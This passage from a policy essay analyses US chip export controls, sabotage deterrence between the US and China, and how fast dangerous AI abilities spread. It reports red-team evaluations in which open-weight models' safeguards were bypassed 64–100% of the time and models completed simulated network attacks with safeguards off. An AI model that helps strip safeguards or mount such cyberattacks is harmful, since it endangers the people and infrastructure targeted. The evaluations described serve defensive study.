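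Scher and colleagues decided against this in their draft because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. Advanced fabs also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, so the harm would extend well beyond AI companies. Any chips that inspectors missed would also become more valuable. In Plan A, a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents has 0.25% of the world's compute, but it would have almost all of the world's compute if everyone else had scrapped their chips.

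## Does deterrence by sabotage need chip denial?

A pause works only if rivals agree to stop or someone forces them to. Deterrence by sabotage could work without any agreement, as long as each government fears that the other would sabotage its data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument has four steps:

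1. A country that had superintelligence to itself might be able to dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless.
2. Other countries couldn't trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded, starting with covert action and escalating to military attack if necessary.
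4. Each country can foresee this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this is already the default. They also recommend it, and want governments to make it safer by discussing which projects they would attack and letting rivals inspect data centres.

### Why the attack has to come first

Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, compares it with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal, which would be worth *V* to the attacker. If it fails, retaliation costs the attacker *D*. Leaving out the cost of preparing the strike, attacking is worthwhile only if

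π*V* > (1 − π)*D*.

With a 10% chance of success, *V* would have to be more than nine times *D*. Countries with well-protected arsenals can therefore wait.

The paper argues that nobody can safely wait in an AGI race, because the winner would dominate the others so completely that they couldn't retaliate. MAIM therefore has to work before anyone wins. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter a country even if it would never find out who was responsible.

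### Four conditions, none of which is a chip shortage

| What deterrence requires | Why it might hold now | Does China have to lack chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals can see a dangerous project | Training the best models takes enormous data centres, and most AI companies have weak security | No. A project with more chips is easier to see |
| Rivals can damage it | Much of the compute is in a few large sites | No, although a country short of chips would take longer to recover |
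| There is time between detection and success | Automated AI research would probably need months or years to produce superintelligence | No, although having fewer chips would slow a Chinese attempt |
| Each side believes the other's threats | Small attacks can show that a government is serious | No. China's threat depends on its hackers and weapons |

All four conditions could hold even if China had as many AI chips as the United States. A country doesn't need a strong AI industry to take part. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage US projects, because it can't compete in AI any other way.

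Hendrycks and colleagues support chip controls, but mainly in a separate part of their strategy, which aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. For deterrence, it matters more that governments know where the chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that verify their own location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, both of which would work on chips that China had bought legally.

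Hendrycks and colleagues also want the United States to make more AI chips at home, in case a war cuts off its supply from Taiwan. Domestic production would affect deterrence too, because a country that can quickly replace its chips has less to fear from sabotage. If China makes 1–2% as many AI chips as US companies do, it would need 50 to 100 times as long to replace the same number of chips. But US companies would lose most of that advantage if they could no longer get chips from Taiwan.

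### Does a wide compute gap make deterrence steadier?

A compute gap gives the United States more time to stop a Chinese bid for superintelligence. By the estimate in the previous section, ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If a US project needed six months to get from automated research to superintelligence, a Chinese project with a tenth of the compute would need about two and a half years. The United States would have that long to notice and respond, while China would have only six months to stop a US bid.

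Chip denial also makes sabotage more attractive to China by making it harder for China to catch up. Delaney points out that China has little to fear from US superintelligence if its own AI stays nearly as good. China might expect to keep up by stealing US models, but it may have too few chips to compete even with the same models.

A lead that looks harmless today could also become dangerous. If AI advanced ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. Hendrycks and Khoja say countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

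On balance, a wide gap in chips probably makes deterrence less stable. The country with more chips is better placed to bid for dominance, and export controls do nothing to slow it down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that changed, slowing China down would do more for stability.

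### How long the conditions can last

Deterrence by sabotage can last only while a dangerous project needs data centres large enough for rivals to find and disable. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last for "some years", until governments can verify one another's projects more reliably. In the original paper, it isn't meant to last for decades.

Algorithmic progress works against it by reducing the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. Suppose the project needs *N* chips now and a government could hide *n*. If algorithmic progress divides *N* by *a* each year and the hidden stock grows by a factor *h*, the project becomes small enough to hide after

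*t* = ln(*N*/*n*) / ln(*a* × *h*)

years. If the project needs a million chips and a government could hide 50,000, this takes 2.7 years with *a* at 3 and no growth in the hidden stock. It takes 1.7 years if the hidden stock doubles every year, and about nine months if *a* is 60 and the stock doesn't grow. Chip denial could keep China's hidden stock from growing, but it wouldn't affect a secret US project.

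A reader of Delaney's review, who assumes threefold progress a year, expects sabotage to delay superintelligence by a few years at most.

Developers may also learn to train a model across many small sites, so that a rival would have to find and disable all of them. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that distributed training and underground data centres could make sabotage fail. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to put underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from the race. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that a rival could threaten to attack an underground site while it was being built.

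The United States might protect its data centres anyway, partly on the advice of researchers at the think tank RAND. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the industry. If both countries did this successfully, neither could threaten the other's projects.

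Better computer security is a problem for the same reason. A company that wants to use its lead for alignment research has to stop rivals from stealing its models, but MAIM requires that those rivals can see what the company is doing. Marsh notes that poor security works a bit like transparency, and that fixing it could make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. The United States would find it hard to rely on both a secure lead and mutual sabotage.

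Very fast AI research could leave rivals too little time to react, even if the project were easy to see. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) warns that automated research might produce superintelligence before a rival could identify the danger and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this would take months to years. But the time to react shrinks as companies build more data centres, because more compute makes an intelligence explosion faster.

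### Could a government tell when to attack?

Hendrycks has suggested that governments treat fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs as a red line that would provoke sabotage if crossed. Wildeford and Delaney object that a country could approach this line in steps too small to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues say that coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, so there may be no obvious day on which research becomes fully automated.

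MIRI adds that a model built for ordinary programming is likely to be better at AI research too. Developers can also keep improving a model after training, in ways they don't entirely foresee. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from the outside.

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence doesn't need an exact line. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the US power grid. A government could also use minor sabotage to show a rival what it won't tolerate. This argument works well for the early stages of a dispute, when a mistake might waste a few weeks of work. A government deciding whether to bomb a data centre would need much better evidence.

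Inspections could provide that evidence, but MIRI sees a circularity in using threats to obtain them. If a government can't detect forbidden research without inspections, its threat to punish that research won't persuade a rival to allow them. It would have to threaten targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres, and the rival might refuse to give in to blackmail.

MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because both are easier to monitor. Chips would then matter a great deal, since a government might threaten to attack a rival for making too many. This red line would also hold back a lot of useful AI, much as a pause would.

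### Would sabotage work without starting a war?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers can return to a saved version of a model, and an attack is unlikely to reach every chip. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have affected. The MIRI article also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both countries usually kept making progress, though more slowly.

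*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), another RAND critique, argues that even a believable threat might not deter a country. The country would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or a rival sabotaged it. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of succeeding, it might as well try, unless trying brings some further loss.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that the country would have to spend heavily on defending its project, and that carrying on despite repeated warnings would give its rivals grounds for stronger measures. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop the country, because threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push it towards safer ones. But if the stronger measures include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, MAIM would rely on the threat of a wider war.

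Mazarr thinks such a war is the main danger. Each government would have to watch the other for ambiguous signs that it was about to succeed, and either might attack too early. Mazarr also thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seems harmless, but they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way.

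Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that governments would threaten each other anyway, and that agreed rules would make them less likely to panic. This reply holds only if governments would attack even without MAIM. Mazarr doubts that they would, because AI is likely to improve gradually and unevenly, and neither government currently seems to expect a sudden defeat.

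Delaney has estimated the odds for the case in which the United States leads:

- There is a 70% chance that China expects US superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that it delays US AI by at least six months through sabotage.
- If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The reader who expects a delay of at most a few years puts the chance at about 60% for low-level sabotage, mainly cyberattacks, and 17% for extreme attacks. Even if deterrence began, it might not last. Delaney thinks whether it lasts would depend heavily on verification.

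### Using force to prolong denial

Under MAIM, both sides remain open to attack and neither tries to win. Plan B, in which the United States uses its lead to do alignment research, would instead extend that lead through sabotage. By the logic of MAIM, China could see this as a bid for dominance and respond with its own sabotage.

Neither Marsh nor Greenblatt gives a figure for how much of Plan B's lead would come from sabotage. By the delay formula, destroying 90% of China's AI compute would add at most 7 to 25 months, depending on *g* × *a*, and destroying half would add 2 to 8.

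The actual gain would be smaller because China would rebuild. Suppose China had 100 units of compute and added 50 a year. An attack that destroyed 90 would leave it with 10. Two years later it would have 110, compared with 200 if nobody had attacked, so the 90% cut would have shrunk to 45%. If suppliers were willing to sell China chips, it could recover faster. Sabotage for this purpose therefore depends on chip denial in a way that MAIM doesn't. Once China could make plenty of its own chips, the United States would have to attack repeatedly or destroy Chinese fabs as well.

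Marsh says sabotage would provide much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war. Even preparing for sabotage is risky, because China might protect its data centres better or attack first.

US analysts have nevertheless started to discuss military force. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a report by the think tank CNAS that raised the possibility of such strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first. According to the summary, many critics called the idea reckless.

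China could retaliate against the chip supply chain. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a war over Taiwan more likely. If such a war shut down TSMC's fabs, the United States would lose its main source of new AI chips. China already has to make many of its own, so it would lose much less.

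## How long can dangerous capabilities be kept from spreading?

A threat to sabotage data centres can deter governments, but not terrorist groups or criminal gangs that have no data centres. The last of the four strategies is to keep the most dangerous AI abilities, such as helping to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon, away from such groups. Its supporters call this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy.

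### Two aims with one name

People also use "nonproliferation" to mean keeping the best AI models from China. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* separates that aim from stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities by distinguishing frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whatever the best models can do at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, no matter how old the model that has it.

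Chip controls on China are meant to limit its ability to compete for the lead in AI. Competing takes a huge number of chips, so the controls can work even if some leak. But terrorists don't need the most advanced model. If a model from 2027 can help them make a biological weapon, it will be just as useful to them in 2030, unless defences have improved by then. Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit who can build the largest clusters.

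| | Keeping the frontier from China | Keeping weapons-related abilities from terrorists, criminals and small states |
|---|---|---|
| What they must lack | Enough chips to match the best US models | Any model above a fixed level of ability |
| How long | Until the leader has used its lead, perhaps three to five years | Until defences are ready, or indefinitely if there is no defence |
| Effect of a small leak | Slight | Possibly enough for an attack |
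| Main controls | Bans on selling chips and chipmaking tools | Safeguards, secure weights and limits on releasing them |
| China's interest | Opposed | Partly shared |

Small states fall somewhere in between, because a government might want thousands of chips and would find it harder to buy them unnoticed.

China and the United States could even cooperate on the second aim. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese members of a long-running dialogue consider whether their countries could coordinate against misuse of AI by non-state groups.

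### Treating chips like uranium

The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, is about terrorists and small rogue states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to control three things:

- Chips: Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and buyers would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check tamper-evident cameras. A chip could also estimate its own location by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if it was in the wrong country.
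- Model weights: Companies would vet their staff and limit who can reach the weights. Governments would agree not to allow the release of any model as capable as an expert virologist.
- Access to models: Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and check the identity of researchers who need fuller access.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to have security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. They don't expect companies to keep out Chinese state hackers, because doing so could take years and would drive away foreign researchers. At least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals.

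Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to enriched uranium because both are physical and hard to make, and having more of either allows a more powerful result. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train models and their scores on standard tests. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute says that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but was at least somewhat enforceable because every weapon depends on a physical bottleneck.

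The comparison between compute and uranium gets worse every year because the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts the amount needed for a bomb at roughly 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If that amount fell to a third of its level each year, as compute requirements do on the lowest estimate, a bomb would need about 100 grams after five years and less than half a gram after ten. Toner imagines a world like this, in which inspectors eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

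Each bomb also needs its own enriched uranium, but a developer can train a model once and then copy it for almost nothing. The comparison with uranium therefore fits training a model much better than using one.

### Why old abilities spread while new ones appear

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that developers get a better model for a given budget, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first.

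In their model, performance is

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, *f*ₕ converts it into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. As technology improves, both functions give more for the same input. For a fixed *p*, the necessary *i* falls, which is the access effect. For a fixed *i*, *p* rises, which is the performance effect.

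The cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Suppose a leading company spends $100 million to train the first model with some dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If better algorithms also cut the computing power needed threefold each year, the cost of training an equal model would fall about 4.2-fold a year. A company with $1 million could then train one after 3.2 years, and a person with $1,000 could after eight. If algorithms improved 60-fold a year instead, the company could do so after about one year and the person after 2.6.

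By then the leading company would have a better model, which it could use for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before anyone with a weaker model could exploit them. But Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why this might fail. Further improvements to models may stop helping with a particular task, in which case everyone else catches up. Some fields may also favour the attacker so strongly that a better model isn't enough for defence. Even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

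Some models that matter for biology need few chips to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues. A single H100 could perform that much computation in about three days, so limits on large chip purchases would not prevent someone from training such a model.

The estimated waits of one to eight years are far too long for general models, because they assume that everyone trains their own. Some developers publish their models' weights, and everyone else gets the capabilities as soon as they can download those weights.

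### How far behind are open-weight models?

The previous estimate of a four-month gap between open-weight and closed models was for overall ability. Researchers have also measured the gap in hacking, the dangerous ability that is easiest to test.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2 with closed models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found similar gaps.

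Later models are about as far behind. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, scored GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, on three harder simulations.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at the same level | Gap |
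|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry, index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
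| AISI, harder simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 5 months |

The simulated networks in AISI's July tests had no human defenders, and AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than measured. AISI also warns that the gap may differ for other abilities. In biology, CAISI found only that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions than US models.

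Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier's performance within a year or less. People might therefore be able to download a model with a new ability about half a year after the ability first appears, and run one on a gaming PC half a year after that.

### From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. It was also the first to complete an AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than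 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Anyone could download the model by the end of August, four to five months after Anthropic's announcement.

Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on Z.ai's model 64–100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and so has an interest in this result, but CAISI had also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 could help develop cyberattacks despite its safeguards.

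Whether GLM-5.3 equalled Mythos Preview depends on the test. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat even newer US models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at turning vulnerabilities into attacks. Barry estimates that it matched the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. If so, Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been the first open-weight model to equal Mythos Preview, in November, since it matched a later model in the Mythos series. Defenders therefore had between four and seven months before an open-weight model equalled Mythos Preview.

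The next such period has already begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. If the gap between closed and downloadable models stays the same, people will be able to download a model with this ability in the first half of 2027.

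### Why governments can't take a model back

Chip controls do very little to keep a model's capabilities from spreading once its weights are public. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 can hold a one-terabyte model, which is about the size of the best open models. MIRI's draft agreement, which is far stricter than any law today, would leave 16 H100s unmonitored. The 140,000 chips that smugglers may have brought into China in 2024 would make more than 10,000 groups of 13.

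Criminals could also rent the chips. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated company attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

To stop people from running a dangerous model, governments would have to move even small clusters into monitored sites, then detect forbidden work or check that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and much harder than preventing the model's training.

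A developer can do little to contain dangerous capabilities after it publishes a model's weights, because users can remove the safeguards and share copies. If it keeps the model closed and runs it on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model.

Any control therefore has to work before release. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so the chip controls on China indirectly help keep dangerous abilities from terrorists. If the controls slow Chinese developers by four months, the lowest figure in the earlier example, they may account for most of the present gap between closed and open models. But the benefit disappears if a US company releases the weights of an equally capable model first. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says the US government's voluntary reviews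 of new models reportedly don't cover open ones so far.

Z.ai and Moonshot could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by much more than four months if they kept the weights of their best models private, whatever happened to China's chip supply.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner recommends accepting that dangerous abilities will spread and using the "adaptation buffer", the time before they do, to build defences. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, so societies should also reduce the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

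The buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Its length is

buffer = warning + gap,

where the warning is the time between the forecast and the first model with the ability, and the gap is the time from that model to a freely available equal. If testers see an ability coming six months ahead and the gap is five months, defenders have 11 months.

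Toner wants to lengthen both parts of the buffer through better forecasts and limited efforts to delay the spread. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the gap by only about a tenth. Forecasting could add more time if governments and companies act on forecasts before they see the capability in use. Toner thinks the buffer has already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI reported that its models were close to providing such help.

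Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about duration. She is happy for companies to keep their best models private for months or years, but thinks trying to keep a fixed ability from everyone indefinitely would need more and more surveillance and still fail. The 2026 evidence supports Toner, at least for hacking. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about as tightly as a company can while still letting outsiders use it, but other developers caught up within months.

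A short buffer may not be enough, though. Toner is pessimistic about a world where AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

### What defenders can do in cybersecurity

Finding flaws in software is now fast. With an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22.

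Getting the fixes to users takes longer. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model worked out the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers until users have installed it.

Software companies can shorten this period by shipping fixes to users sooner after publishing them, but they can't make everyone install them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, partly to protect people who are slow to update.

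Browsers are an easy case because most of them update automatically. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable browsers get a fix each week, while half of the remaining vulnerable hospital devices get one each year. After five months, almost all the browsers would be fixed, but 75% of the devices would still be vulnerable. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web similarly argues that a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

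In October 2026, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people called the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that emergency security teams were overstretched. Lambert, who supports open models, sees this partly as a good sign because more people are fixing more flaws, but expects the number of new vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

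Some useful defences don't depend on fixing every device. Toner suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Within a few months, a hospital could isolate its old equipment from the internet and practise working without computers, even if replacing the equipment took years. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the agencies no longer believe governments can limit powerful hacking AI to benign users.

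### Why biology needs longer

Biological defences are slower to deploy because they can't be sent out like software updates. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, even with enormous funding. Factories then had to make billions of doses.

Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, lists several measures as a rough sketch. They would take very different amounts of time:

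- Governments could buy masks and other protective equipment within months if factories had spare capacity. These would help against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has seen yet.
- Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and what they ask for. Some could start quickly, but closing the gaps would take laws in many countries.
- Better systems for detecting outbreaks would probably take years to build.
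- Drugs that work against many viruses, or a vaccine against all kinds of flu, could take a decade or more. Researchers have already pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades.

Screening DNA orders resembles controlling uranium more closely than controlling AI chips does. Better algorithms may reduce the number of chips an attacker needs, but the attacker would still need physical materials. Screening can therefore keep working after a dangerous model has spread, as long as attackers can't easily make those materials themselves.

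A buffer of four to seven months is long enough to buy masks and start screening, but much too short to develop new drugs. Pilz and colleagues think governments should prepare early to restrict the spread of capabilities that require such slow defences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a ban on releasing expert-level virology models for the same purpose. If the slowest defences take ten years, the ban would have to last about that long, and Chinese developers would have to follow it. Meanwhile, training such a model would keep getting cheaper.

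## When is a short denial worth most, and what can it be traded for?

Suppliers probably can't deny China chips for the ten years that the slowest biological defences might take. If they can do so for only a few years, the value of the denial depends heavily on whether very powerful AI arrives during that time.

ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a summary from a law and economics research centre, treats this as the main disagreement about the controls. It contrasts Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who predicted very powerful AI by 2026–27 and supported strong controls, with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. Thompson doubts that controls will work if such AI takes a decade or more to arrive, because China could learn to make its own chips in the meantime.

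The 2029 date for powerful AI falls between Anthropic's forecast of 2028 and the 2030 date in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The 2040 date represents the slow progress Thompson has in mind.

### The same five years, with powerful AI in 2029 or 2040

Suppose suppliers deny China chips from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. China begins with 100 units of compute. With free access to chips, its compute would double every year. Under denial, its compute grows by 25% a year through domestic production and smuggling. After 2031, China adds as many chips each year as it would have without the denial, either because suppliers sell to it again or because its own fabs make enough.

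| Powerful AI arrives | China's compute without denial | China's compute with denial | Delay bought, with *a* at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 800 | 195 | 13 months |
| End of 2040 | 1,638,000 | 1,636,000 | Less than a day |

In the 2029 case, the first three years of denial create the gap and the last two preserve it while the leader works on alignment. In the 2040 case, almost all of China's chips date from after the denial, so it hardly matters how few it had in 2031. The example leaves out any lasting harm to Chinese labs from running fewer experiments for five years, but published research would help them catch up.

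An early denial could even help China. If it led China to build a bigger chip industry that gave it 50% more compute in 2040, China would reach the same capability 2.7 months sooner.

Denial can be worthwhile even if governments aren't sure of the early date. If 2029 and 2040 are the only possible dates, denial delays China on average when the chance of 2029 is above about 17%.

The date also affects which items are worth denying. A new ban on chips could affect Chinese models within a year or two, once labs ran short of chips to train on. A new ban on chipmaking machines would affect only the fabs that China has yet to equip, so it would probably take about five years to affect the models, which is too late for 2029.

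### Do controls shorten their own life?

Controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace foreign technology. Yoon, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied this with a game-theoretic model, which Ansari summarises. In the model, very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones let evasion continue. The best controls it finds combine targeted enforcement with costs that exporters can bear. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a different model, in which the United States moves first and China responds, and emphasises the hard choices controls force on China. Such models can show that a backlash is possible, but measuring its size requires data.

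The best data come from an older rule, a 2007 US restriction on exports to China of 59 kinds of product with both civilian and military uses. Officials had listed 77 but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

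The rule cut the firms' imports of the restricted products by 55%, even counting purchases from other countries. But their R&D spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, relative to the other firms. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many related patents as before.

This is good evidence that controls encourage research, though a patent doesn't prove that anyone has built a working machine. The 18 products also weren't a random sample, since officials considered each product's military value and whether China could buy it elsewhere.

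More research might not bring forward Chinese EUV machines by much. At ASML's pace, China would need at least 12 years from its 2025 prototype to reach commercial production. If controls made the work 20% faster, it would take ten years. If progress were proportional to R&D spending, a 49% increase in spending would reduce it to eight. Eight years is probably too short, because money can't speed up some steps, such as running a machine for months to test its reliability.

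China's total spending on chipmaking tools is harder to interpret. The table uses figures from the industry associations, including SEMI (2022) and SEAJ (2026).

| Year | China's purchases | Share of world purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | 26% |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | 29% |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 34% |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $49.3 billion | 37% |

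China's purchases of chipmaking tools rose 58% in 2021, before the US controls of October 2022. They fell 5% in 2022 (SEMI, 2023), then grew about 20% a year for the next three years. The controls may have affected these purchases. Purchases rose worldwide in 2021, but China's share rose sharply only after 2022, perhaps because Chinese fabs were stocking up before the rules became tighter. Weak demand elsewhere also raised China's share. South Korea, for example, spent 7% less in 2023, according to The Star's *Global semiconductor manufacturing equipment sales dip to US$106.3bil in 2023* (2024).

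These totals include foreign tools, so they don't show how independent China has become. Before the controls, Chinese toolmakers had only 10–15% of their home market, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. By 2025 they had 35%, measured by the number of tools installed. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) puts their share of new purchases at about 23% by value. Chinese tools are probably cheaper on average, and fabs still import many of the most expensive tools. According to the same article, a worldwide tool shortage has also pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic suppliers, so the controls don't explain the whole increase.

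Chinese toolmakers have gained most where the technology is easier to copy. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) found that in 2025 they won market share in deposition, etching and cleaning tools and in ion implanters, which embed charged atoms in silicon. Lithography remained one of their weakest areas, and they lost share in packaging and testing tools.

China's drive for self-reliance began long before the controls. CSIS dates the most ambitious programme to 2014–15 and cites an estimate that the government has since spent $150 billion on it. The programme aimed to have domestic companies supply 70% of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied only about 30%. China's share of the world's fab capacity had already risen from 9% in 2010 to 17% in 2020, according to SEMI.

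The controls gave this programme more willing customers, but some of the extra effort is wasted on duplication. Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* reports that dozens of Chinese firms now make tools with no major differences between them.

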